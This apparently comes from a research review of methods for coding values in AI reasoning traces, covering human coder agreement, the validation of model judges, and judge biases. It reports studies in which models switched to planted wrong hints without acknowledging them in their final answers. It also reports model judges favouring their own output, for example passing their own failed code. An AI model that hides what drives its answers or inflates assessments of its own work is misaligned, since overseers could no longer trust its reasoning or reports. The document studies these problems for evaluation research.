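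Vague rules cause disagreement among careful coders too. In one case described by Epstein and colleagues, a post warned that a solar storm was about to reach Earth. One reader saw care for others, because the author had shared useful information. Another saw humility and a love of nature, because the northern lights are a reminder of the Earth's beauty. The first reader coded the act of posting, while the second coded the subject of the post. They may well have had the same ideas of care and humility, and a rule about what to code could have resolved the disagreement.

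*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) reports a similar problem from extending the collection of arguments. Some crowdworkers were confused by arguments whose conclusions mentioned values. The researchers manually checked 727 arguments, including those where the program that combined the coders' answers gave a borderline result, and changed labels where they thought it necessary. Such corrections make the labels more consistent but replace the coders' reading with the researchers'.

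Coders sometimes disagree because the text itself is ambiguous. A tweet may be too short to show what its author cares about, and no definition can supply the missing context. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers posts from a Chinese social network, reports higher kappas for about half of its topics and suggests that those topics were more explicitly moral. If ambiguity is the cause, any group of coders, however well trained, should disagree about the same texts.

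Finally, coders may understand a value differently. One reader of a post about an American footballer who thanked a primary-school teacher saw loyalty and care towards the people who had helped him. Another wrote, "It is about his success", and saw achievement. They may have disagreed partly because, again, they chose to code different parts of the story. If a coder understands a value differently from others, that difference should be consistent across texts, which is why the studies that model each coder are useful.

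Consistency alone doesn't show whether a coder who disagrees with others has made a mistake or reads the text differently. Someone who misread the definition of humility at the start will make the same mistake every time, and a program can learn that mistake as easily as a considered opinion. To tell the two apart, researchers can show coders the definition again and ask them to explain their label. A coder who has made a mistake will usually correct it, while one who reads the text differently can defend the label.

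Low agreement on a value doesn't by itself show that people understand it differently. Ren and colleagues found less agreement about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness, and took this as a sign that the first three are more subjective. Those three are also the rarest in the corpus, so the prevalence problem may explain part of the difference.

### One correct label or several

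Researchers disagree about how to handle the remaining differences between coders. Kiesel and colleagues combined their coders' answers into one set of labels, using a program that estimates how reliable each coder is. For future work, they recommend training people on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

The best argument for holding coders to a codebook is that it fixes the meaning of each label before coding starts. If coders apply their own ideas of honesty, a finding that one model expresses honesty in 40 per cent of its traces and another in 30 per cent may only reflect who coded which traces. Coders who depart from the codebook are measuring something else, even if their own idea of honesty is reasonable.

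Other researchers regard disagreement as information about the text and its readers. In *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues aim to predict which arguments people will read as expressing different values, because a single combined label can hide that disagreement. Hoover and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on agreement can inflate it artificially. They told their students to aim for consistency but to avoid rules of thumb that would make them match others at the expense of their own judgement.

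Their strongest point is that a combined label reflects the views of whoever happened to do the coding. Ten of the 13 students who coded the tweets were liberal to some degree, and on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5 they rated the importance of purity at 1.46 on average, compared with 3.67 for care. People who cared more about purity might have found it in more tweets. A combined label can also hide how close the vote was. Hoover and colleagues accepted a label if at least half of a tweet's coders chose it. For election tweets read by an even number of students, 61 per cent of the accepted labels had exactly half the votes.

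A more diverse group of coders would not necessarily produce different labels. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, none of eight characteristics, including age, religion and political orientation, significantly predicted whether people agreed with the machine-written values. Epstein and colleagues found some differences between Republicans and other readers but almost none by age. Individuals within these groups may still differ a lot.

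Which side is right depends on the claim researchers want to make. To say how the public would read a model's reasoning, they need a broad sample of readers and should report how their readings differ. Most studies of reasoning traces make a narrower claim, that the model gave a certain value as a reason. That claim requires a shared definition of the value, and researchers can legitimately train coders to follow it as long as they don't simply talk them into agreement. They can check this by giving the codebook to new coders who weren't in the discussions. If the new coders' labels match the original ones, the agreement comes from the written rules.

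If a trace still supports two readings, it's better to keep every coder's label, as Hoover and colleagues did, and let later users decide how to combine them.

### What changes when people code reasoning traces

Reasoning traces may be easier to code than tweets in one respect. The arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected seldom name the values behind them, so coders had to work out why, for instance, someone would want every criminal prosecuted. Models often spell out such reasons, for example by writing that choosing by social status would be unethical, which leaves coders less to infer.

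Length, however, lowers agreement, because coders have far more chances to miss something in a long trace than in a tweet. Suppose a long trace mentions fairness once, in passing, and each of two coders has an 80 per cent chance of noticing it. If they work independently, both will notice it 64 per cent of the time and only one will notice it 32 per cent of the time. They would therefore disagree about roughly a third of such traces, even with no difference of opinion about fairness.

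Unless the codebook has a rule for options that the model rejects, coders' lists of values will also diverge more as the model considers and rejects more options. Measured agreement might then be high for a model that reasons briefly and low for one that examines every alternative, even if both models end up relying on the same values.

Some values will be present in nearly every trace, which makes kappa hard to use. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception, had the same problem with quality criteria. Coders checked 200 traces, and on some criteria almost all of them passed. When one coder passed every trace and the other failed just one, agreement was 99.5 per cent but kappa was 0. When both passed every trace, kappa could not be calculated. To test agreement on a common value such as helpfulness, researchers therefore need to include enough traces that lack it.

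There is little direct evidence of how far coders agree about values. The MoralLens check had two people independently code values in models' reasoning, but they had only eight responses in common. A more useful test would have several people code the same few hundred traces, drawn from models that reason at different lengths, and mark the passage that supports each label. The researchers could then see whether two coders had read the same passage differently or one of them had missed it. Clearer definitions would help with differing readings, and shorter coding sessions or a second reading would help with missed passages.

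## How closely model judges match human coders

When a study uses a model judge to code thousands of traces, people can code only a small sample of them. The reliability of the results for the rest depends on how closely the judge matched the human coders on that sample and on whether the comparison was fair.

### Validating a judge

Like a codebook, a judge's prompt needs testing on unused traces from every model and kind of prompt in the study. The sample should include enough traces that express each value and enough that don't. If 2 per cent of traces express a value, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four of them. Researchers can add traces that the judge has labelled with the value, but they also need plenty that it hasn't, to find the cases it missed. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models hold their position or give in under attack, sampled 152 responses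 from across the models and from both outcomes.

At least two people then code each trace independently, using the same codebook as the judge but without seeing the judge's labels. People who see the labels first tend to agree with them, as the reviewers of Claude's extracted values may have done. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared two messages written by AI agents and submitted their own labels and reasons before seeing an AI-generated summary of the differences. They could then correct anything they had overlooked.

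The next step is to compare the judge with each person, and each person with the others, on the same measure. Many studies instead compare the judge with the average of several people, which flatters the judge because averaging cancels some of the individual errors. Figures from Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, show how misleading this can be. Three experts had rated the coherence of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, and any two experts' scores correlated at about 0.56. A model judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the average of all three, so it seems to have matched a human expert. But one expert's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of the other two, so the judge did considerably worse than a person on a comparable test. (The experts had seen each other's first scores before giving their final ones, which may have raised their agreement.)

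Comparing a judge's scores with human scores takes more than one statistic. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, combines several. Correlations show whether the judge ranks texts as people do, and the average absolute error shows how far its scores are from theirs. Cohen's kappa at the pass mark measures agreement on the most important decision, whether a text passes. The reliability of the human scores shows how good a standard they are. For yes-or-no value labels, most of this information comes from kappa and the counts of the four possible pairs of judge and human labels.

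All of these comparisons need to be made separately for each value, since a judge that agrees with human coders at 0.80 on nine values and 0.30 on the tenth still averages 0.75.

### Values in interviews and in models' answers

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with experts on transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews in which people in China talked about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts independently marked the most prominent of Schwartz's specific values in each interview. The researchers converted these to the ten basic values and used the three with the most votes as the reference labels. Agreement between the experts was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.389).

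The researchers set a human standard by scoring each expert against the combined labels of the others. They then scored four models, averaging over eight combinations of prompt and transcript format. Rank-biased overlap, in the last column, compares ordered lists and gives the most weight to the top-ranked items.

| Coder | Values named (F1) | Values named (Jaccard) | Ranking (rank-biased overlap) |
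|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

Qwen3 named the right values about as often as an expert did, but ranked them much less accurately. A study that keeps only the judge's top label, or gives it extra weight, relies on that less accurate ranking.

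The near match between Qwen3 and the experts on which values appear is less impressive than it looks. Picking three of the ten values at random would give an F1 score of about 30. DeepSeek scored below that, and the experts scored only 28 points above it. Always naming the three most common values, without reading the interviews, would score higher than random picks, and comparing Qwen3 with that baseline would show how much reading the interviews improved its score. With 12 interviews, the 1.6-point gap between Qwen3 and the experts could also easily be due to chance.

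Kostina and colleagues also tested whether each judge model's answers varied more from prompt to prompt on the values that the experts disagreed about more. The correlation was highest for Qwen3, at 0.457. DeepSeek's answers varied almost exactly as much as the experts' did, but its labels were the worst. Variation between a judge's runs is therefore only a rough guide to which texts people would find ambiguous.

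The value-conflict study by Zhang and colleagues coded the visible answers that models gave to dilemmas, such as whether an athlete about to break a record should stop to help a rival. For each of the two values in conflict, GPT-4o scored how much the answer's author resembled someone who holds the value, from 1 to 6, and how far the answer defended or criticised it, from −2 to 2. Three data-science students and a second judge, Qwen3.6-plus, scored 150 of the answers, 25 from each of six models. The table gives the average correlations.

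| Comparison | Resemblance | Defence or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a student | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two students | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

GPT-4o's scores correlated with the students' scores almost as strongly as the students' scores correlated with each other. But these correlations are averages over ten values, and those for single values would be very imprecise. If the sample had the same mix of dilemmas as the full study, each value had only about 25 to 38 scores. With 25 scores, an observed correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.50 to 0.88.

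The correlations also can't show whether a judge is always too strict about one value, because the researchers calculated them separately for each value, and a constant error doesn't change a correlation. But the study is about how values rank, and if GPT-4o scored universalism half a point too low in every answer, universalism would fall in the ranking. Subtracting each model's average score, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes general strictness but not strictness about a single value. Comparing GPT-4o's average score for each value with the students' average would reveal this error.

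Agreement between the two model judges adds little evidence that their coding is accurate. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with the second model than with the student coders, which could mean that the models are more careful than the students or that they make the same mistakes.

The highest figure, the correlation of 0.874 with the models' own questionnaire ratings, may be the weakest evidence. On the questionnaire, each model had to write a rating from 1 to 6 and then explain it in a sentence or two. GPT-4o then scored the response, also from 1 to 6. Unless the researchers removed the rating first, GPT-4o could have copied it. Even without the number, the explanation would largely restate the rating, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o codes answers to dilemmas.

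### From answers to reasoning traces

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human coders on safety rather than values. Three people and two model judges scored the same 80 texts, a mix of reasoning traces and final answers. Each score, from 1 to 5, rated how badly a text violated one of 20 principles, such as privacy or child safety. Kappa in the table measures agreement on whether a score was at least 4, the threshold for calling a text unsafe.

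| Measure | Two people: traces | Two people: answers | Judge and person: traces | Judge and person: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.623 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.741 |
| Identical scores | 80.9% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |

Traces were harder to score than answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to traces being longer and noisier. The difference in kappa was larger for people (0.060) than for model judges (0.033), perhaps because people are more likely to miss a passing remark in a long text. But 80 texts are too few to be confident about differences of this size.

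The researchers also pooled all 20 principles before calculating agreement. Everyone can see that a question about poisoning food has nothing to do with intellectual property, and easy scores like these raise the correlation even if people disagree about how severe the relevant violations are. Pooling common and rare values would have the same effect, because coders who knew only that helpfulness is common and tradition is rare would already agree to some extent. The researchers also deliberately balanced safe and unsafe texts in the sample, so kappa would probably be lower on the full dataset, where severe violations are rare.

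One of the study's main findings is that traces scored as more harmful than answers for all 15 models tested, but the largest average gap was 0.028 on the five-point scale. Judges that were very slightly stricter with traces than with answers could produce a gap that small, and agreement of 85 per cent is too low to rule that out. The researchers could check by comparing the judges' average scores with people's, separately for traces and answers. Individual cases, such as a trace that discusses poisons in detail before the model refuses to help, don't depend on this gap.

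Judges do much better when the question is concrete. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models mathematical problems, many of them impossible. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether each model had tried to solve the problem or had called it unsolvable. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 reasoning traces. The judge's kappa with each researcher was 0.94, and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.96. These figures correspond to two or three disagreements in 100 traces.

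This task had two labels, and every trace received exactly one. The judge's prompt also had rules for likely borderline cases. Partial solutions, wrong reasoning and failed attempts counted as trying to solve the problem, and if the model's position changed, the judge had to use the final one. Value codebooks rarely have rules this clear, and a trace can express several values without settling on one. The human coders were also two of the study's authors, so people who knew the task only from the written rules might have agreed less.

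Even so, it isn't entirely clear what the labels measure. The paper says they record the model's "dominant behavior" throughout the trace, but the prompt calls for its final position. If a model spends three pages calculating and then declares the problem impossible, its dominant behaviour was trying to solve the problem, but its final position is that the problem can't be solved. Because the judge and the coders worked from the same prompt, their agreement (a kappa of 0.94) can't show which of these the labels capture.

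Researchers could make value labels more concrete by splitting them into specific questions. For honesty, a judge could answer whether the model states in its trace that misleading the user would be wrong, and whether it gives this as a reason for its final decision. Coders would probably agree more on these questions than on whether the trace expresses honesty, but the answers would cover less of what people mean by honesty.

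### Does higher agreement mean better labels?

Tamber and colleagues raised agreement between model judges by showing them examples labelled by people. The judges coded AI agents' messages and other actions, not their reasoning traces, for whether they leaked private information or left out something the task required. Before scoring a new response, each judge read two other responses to the same prompt, along with people's labels and explanations. Average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks.

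To test whether the labels were also more accurate, the researchers carefully labelled 60 responses themselves. For leaks, the judges' average kappa with these labels was 0.45 when they saw no annotations, 0.54 when they saw annotations of another response to the same prompt, and 0.59 when they also saw annotations of the response they were scoring. The 0.54 is the fairer figure, because in practice nobody will have annotated the text that a judge is scoring. The annotators' majority label had a kappa of 0.62 with the researchers' labels.

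Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, rewrote the codebook instead. Their judges rated the quality of texts such as stories, essays and translations. A reasoning model rated each text up to 16 times, and the researchers kept a trace in which it reached the human rating. Another model then turned the kept traces into step-by-step instructions and more detailed descriptions of each score. Four judges from different developers used both the old and new codebooks. The researchers reported agreement as an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters score the same items.

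| Method | Between judges | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Showing annotations: leaks (kappa) | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.45 → 0.54 |
| Showing annotations: omissions (kappa) | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.37 |
| New codebook: average of eight tasks (intraclass correlation) | 0.580 → 0.621 | 0.388 → 0.429 |
| New codebook: how engaging a story is (intraclass correlation) | 0.883 → 0.810 | 0.514 → 0.559 |

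Showing the judges annotations improved their consistency much more than their accuracy. The two tests used different responses, and the judges saw fewer annotations in the accuracy test, so the gains aren't exactly comparable. But a larger gain in consistency is to be expected, because judges that see the same annotations will agree with each other even where the annotations are wrong.

The new codebook improved the judges' agreement with people and with each other by the same amount on average, but for engaging stories the judges moved closer to people and further from each other. *Through the Judge's Eyes* suggests that the original codebook may have encouraged a bias that all the judges shared. For three of the five collections of texts, the researchers discarded items on which people's ratings varied widely, so it is unclear how much the method would help with ambiguous items.

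The same study trained smaller judges on the kept traces. One judge's average rank correlation with people rose from 0.197 to 0.281, whereas training on the ratings alone left it at 0.191. Learning the reasons therefore seems to have helped on average, but the correlation on the "engaging stories" label fell from 0.275 to 0.048. A higher average can hide a large drop on one label, which is another reason to check each value separately.

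Researchers can also combine several judges. In the interview study, a majority vote among three models scored about 9.5 points higher on F1 than the models did individually. Given the individual averages, that implies a score of roughly 55.5, slightly below Qwen3 alone. Voting seems mainly to have made up for the weaker models, although it did raise the score for ranking values to about 40, compared with Qwen3's 37. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make, and all four named security far more often than the experts did.

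For value coding, showing the judge human annotations would best suit studies that collect many traces from each prompt. People could code two traces for each dilemma, and the judge could read these before coding the rest. Researchers would still need a separate set of human-coded traces to test whether this made the labels more accurate, because agreement between judges doesn't measure accuracy.

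### Is it enough to agree as well as people do?

Many researchers consider a model judge good enough once it agrees with human coders as well as they agree with each other. This standard treats human agreement as the highest level a judge can be expected to reach. It is practical because a fixed requirement, such as a kappa of 0.80, would rule out most human coders of values, and it makes little sense to demand more of a judge than of the person it replaces.

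The standard works well when people agree closely. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts and 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and 27 models met the researchers' criteria. For 23 of these, average agreement with the experts was within one standard deviation of the experts' agreement with each other. The other four agreed with the experts more than a person typically would. Han and colleagues leave open whether those four are more reliable or are oversimplifying difficult cases.

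*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalises the standard with a procedure that leaves out each human coder in turn and tests whether the judge agrees with the others about as well as that person did. This procedure requires the same people to label every text. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with, for example, three human labels each, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one label per text with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10 per cent.

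Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts are often enough. They tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and the judge passed in 35 per cent of 201 combinations. The pass rate rose to 47 per cent with the best of five prompts for each judge, although choosing a prompt by its results gives a judge several chances to pass.

The 10 per cent margin makes the test more lenient when people agree less. With three labels per text, the new panel contains one pair of people and two pairs of a judge and a person. If alpha between people is h, and the judge uses each label about as often as they do, its own agreement with them needs to be only about

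h − 0.15 × (1 − h)

for it to pass in a large sample.

| Agreement between people | Agreement a judge needs |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | below 0 |

When human agreement is below about 0.13, a judge that assigned labels at random could pass the test. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, but even then a judge could pass while agreeing very little with the human coders. This is a practical problem for value coding, since overall agreement in the studies of tweets, arguments and interviews ranged from 0.16 to 0.49.

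Less formal comparisons have the same weakness. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, two people coding whether a model had given in agreed with a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The paper concludes that most of the error comes from ambiguous cases near the boundary rather than from the judge. That may be true, but vague rules or careless coders would produce the same numbers. The human kappa also comes from only 30 responses, so if the two labels were about equally common, the true value could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.72.

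*Beyond correlation* (2024) explains why a poor judge can look good on disputed texts. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, any third answer must match one of them. On those texts, a judge that answered at random would agree with each person half the time, even though the two people never agreed with each other. The paper therefore recommends examining results separately by how much people agreed. When several people independently gave a trace the same label, a good judge should nearly always give it too, and ambiguity is an unlikely explanation if it doesn't.

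High agreement between models does not make up for low agreement between people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelling the outcomes of research questions in astronomy agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different developers reached 0.60 with each other. The model judge was not clearly worse than a human coder, but the paper concludes that neither people nor models could label the outcomes reliably. It proposes using fewer labels, with conditions that coders can check, and measuring human agreement before testing any judge.

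Human raters can agree closely with each other and still measure the wrong thing. The news summaries that Narayanan analysed also had ratings from five crowdworkers, whose scores correlated well with each other (about 0.62 between one worker and the average of the rest). The largest judge's correlation, averaged over four qualities including coherence and fluency, was 0.55 with the experts but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' just as badly.

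The experts and crowdworkers had apparently responded to different things. The system that wrote the summary explained about 27 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings but only 1 per cent in the crowdworkers', which depended more on the news article. Something similar could happen with values if coders labelled a trace as expressing care whenever the dilemma involved an injury, whatever the model wrote. The coders would agree with each other, and a judge could match them perfectly, but their labels couldn't show which models appeal to care. Researchers can look for this problem by checking how much the human labels differ between models that answered the same prompts. A small difference is a reason to reread the traces, but it doesn't prove the labels are wrong, because the models may be alike.

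Two coders' disagreements may also partly cancel out over thousands of traces, whereas a single judge's mistakes can all go in the same direction. In Machidon and colleagues' study of moral reasons, the models overlapped with people nearly as much as people did with each other, but the models chose "morally wrong" far more often. A judge like that could match the level of agreement between people and still distort every count based on its labels.

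Human agreement is not a true ceiling either. If two readers agree poorly because each makes different mistakes, the average of many readers can still be reliable, and a good judge could match it better than any one reader does. Narayanan estimates the reliability of an average with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k readers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two readers, r, is 0.20, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71. The highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with that average is the square root of its reliability, which is 0.65 for three readers and 0.85 for ten. When people agree poorly about a value even with a clear codebook, researchers can have more of them read each trace and compare the judge's correlation with the higher maximum.

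## Systematic errors of model judges

A model judge can mislabel many traces and still get the total right if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose a judge codes 1,000 reasoning traces for honesty. It misses honesty in 50 traces that express it and wrongly finds it in 50 others. A tenth of the labels are wrong, but the share of traces labelled with honesty is exactly right. If all 100 mistakes are traces wrongly labelled with honesty, the share is ten percentage points too high. Coding 100,000 traces would shrink the random sampling error to a fraction of a point, but the share would still be ten points too high.

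Rankings of the models suffer too if the judge finds honesty more readily in one model's prose than in another's.

Judges can also agree because they make the same systematic error. Suppose a model mentions honesty in 100 traces only to dismiss it, and two judges treat any mention as an expression of the value. Both will wrongly label all 100 traces with honesty, and a researcher comparing their labels will count 100 agreements.

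### Three classifiers and the same 10,276 traces

The best evidence from reasoning traces concerns hints rather than values. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of deciding whether a trace acknowledges a planted hint. Twelve reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. For example, the models were told that a Stanford professor believed the wrong answer (a sycophancy hint) or that the automated grading system expected it (a grader hint). Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer.

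A keyword search with 38 patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of these traces. Having three model judges vote on the traces the search missed raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found acknowledgements in 69.7 per cent. With so many traces, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so it can't explain the differences.

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed often about both sycophancy and grader hints, but with very different effects on the totals.

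| Hint | Both yes | Only pipeline yes | Only Sonnet yes | Both no | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |

For grader hints, the 543 disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the rates were similar, at 80.6 and 77.7 per cent. For sycophancy hints, all but two of the 885 disagreements went in the same direction, so the rates were 97.3 and 53.9 per cent.

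Young attributes the sycophancy gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes the professor's suggestion, works through the chemistry and says it has reached the same answer. The keyword search counts the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, does not count it, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Both labels are defensible because the two methods measure different things.

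The companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), shows that the pipeline's three judges had the same instructions as Sonnet. But they saw only the traces that the keyword search had missed, and by Young's breakdown the search alone had already accepted 96.8 per cent of the sycophancy traces. The dispute was therefore mainly between a word search and a judge, not between judges reading the same text. (The breakdown by hint type implies an overall keyword rate of about 82 per cent rather than 74.4, so it is unclear exactly how much the three judges added.)

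The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

The choice of which text to code matters even more. In the companion study, a simpler keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93 per cent of reasoning traces and in none of the final answers.

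Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which classifier was most accurate. It is evidence about coding traces rather than values, but value labels are also ambiguous between mentioning a value and depending on it.

### Stable judges can be biased

Running a judge again won't reveal a consistent bias, because the judge will probably repeat it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested this in *Reliability without Validity*, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. The judges compared pairs of answers from three collections. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, JudgeBench records which is objectively correct, and RewardBench records which is better. The researchers measured agreement with these labels, consistency over three to five repeated runs, and the effects of answer order and length.

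On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. If guessing produced agreement a third of the time, as they assume, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from the percentages but apparently included when calculating kappa.

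Their results on consistency matter more for value coding. Position bias in the table is 0 if each position wins equally often and 0.5 if the same position always wins.

| Judge | Consistency across runs (alpha) | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.875 |
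| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 0.372 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, though the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that it isn't a bad sign in itself.

Judges' rankings also depended on the collection used for testing. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two collections, swapping the order of the answers, and checking for position bias before trusting high consistency. All their tests concerned the quality or correctness of answers, so a good result on them is not evidence that a judge can code values.

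### Text from the judge's own family

Judges tend to favour text written by themselves or by related models. Those answers may also be better, so measuring the bias requires separating favouritism from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) did this for four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, by comparing how often the same answers won when the judge came from the same family and when it came from another. Answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often with a judge from their own family. Simply comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. With quality held constant, it was 7.6 points for both.

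Familiarity probably explains much of this preference. Each token (a word or piece of a word) was about twice as predictable to the judges in text from their own model family, and controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61 per cent. This association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used a format much closer to coding, in which judges give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Some criteria were objective enough for a program to check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 seldom made mistakes (its verdicts were 97 per cent accurate). On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges favoured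 their own output, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

The medical conversations had no objective answer, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points, while Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with those of unrelated models. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which suggests that value labels may also be prone to this bias because they are so open to interpretation.

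Model judges' preference for their own work may depend on the prose itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, without writing any of the text, then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But sets scored 0.4 points higher on average when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

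*CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, reports no strong pattern of judges scoring models from their own family more leniently, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

None of these studies coded values. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), in which models mostly preferred their own explanations of why a scenario was biased. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B labelled texts it had written, and two other labellers found largely the same top five categories. This is somewhat reassuring, but the categories were topics, which leave less room for favouritism than values do. Whether models favour their own output matters for studies such as Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled conversations from three Claude models, including itself.

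### The order of the labels

Coding one trace at a time avoids errors caused by the order of the answers, but the order of the labels can still affect the judge's choice. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) explains that a language model processes each word's position along with its meaning, so moving a label changes the input and can change the label's probability.

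In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models rate the sentiment of 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative. Between 8.5 and 19.5 per cent of the ratings changed, depending on the model. But when the models sampled their answers with some randomness, as they usually do in practice, up to 16 per cent of ratings changed even between two runs of an identical prompt. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale caused significantly more changes than repeating the prompt.

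Reversing the scale also gives each number an unfamiliar meaning, which may be harder for a model than reading the same labels in a different order. *Maya a1* (2026) reports a less demanding test that rotated lists of three or five categories. Only 0 to 2.4 per cent of one model's labels changed, but the tasks were easy, and the model was at least 96 per cent accurate on all of them.

Neither study tested the coding of values. A judge choosing from 19 overlapping values faces more close calls than one sorting support tickets, so the lower figure may not apply.

 

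### Length and moral vocabulary

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. This bias may have faded. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, although they tested only one set of instructions.

A judge may assign too many labels to a long trace because more passages could trigger one. But a long trace may also express more values, so a correlation between length and the number of labels doesn't prove bias. Nobody appears to have separated these two effects for values. Cutting traces short can instead make judges miss values. The three judges in Young's pipeline saw only the first 4,000 characters of a trace. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B had 3,818 tokens, or perhaps 15,000 characters, so the judges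 would have missed most of it.

Fluent moral language could mislead a model judge, much as keywords can mislead a search. The judge may label dignity and respect because a trace mentions them, even when they play no part in the decision, and may miss the same values in a plainly worded trace that relies on them. *BiasScope* (2026) lists "moral grandstanding", the use of moral talk to appear virtuous, among judge biases. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that wording that highlights moral values shifts models' verdicts on dilemmas. But those models were not coding text, and the size of the effect on value labels is unknown.

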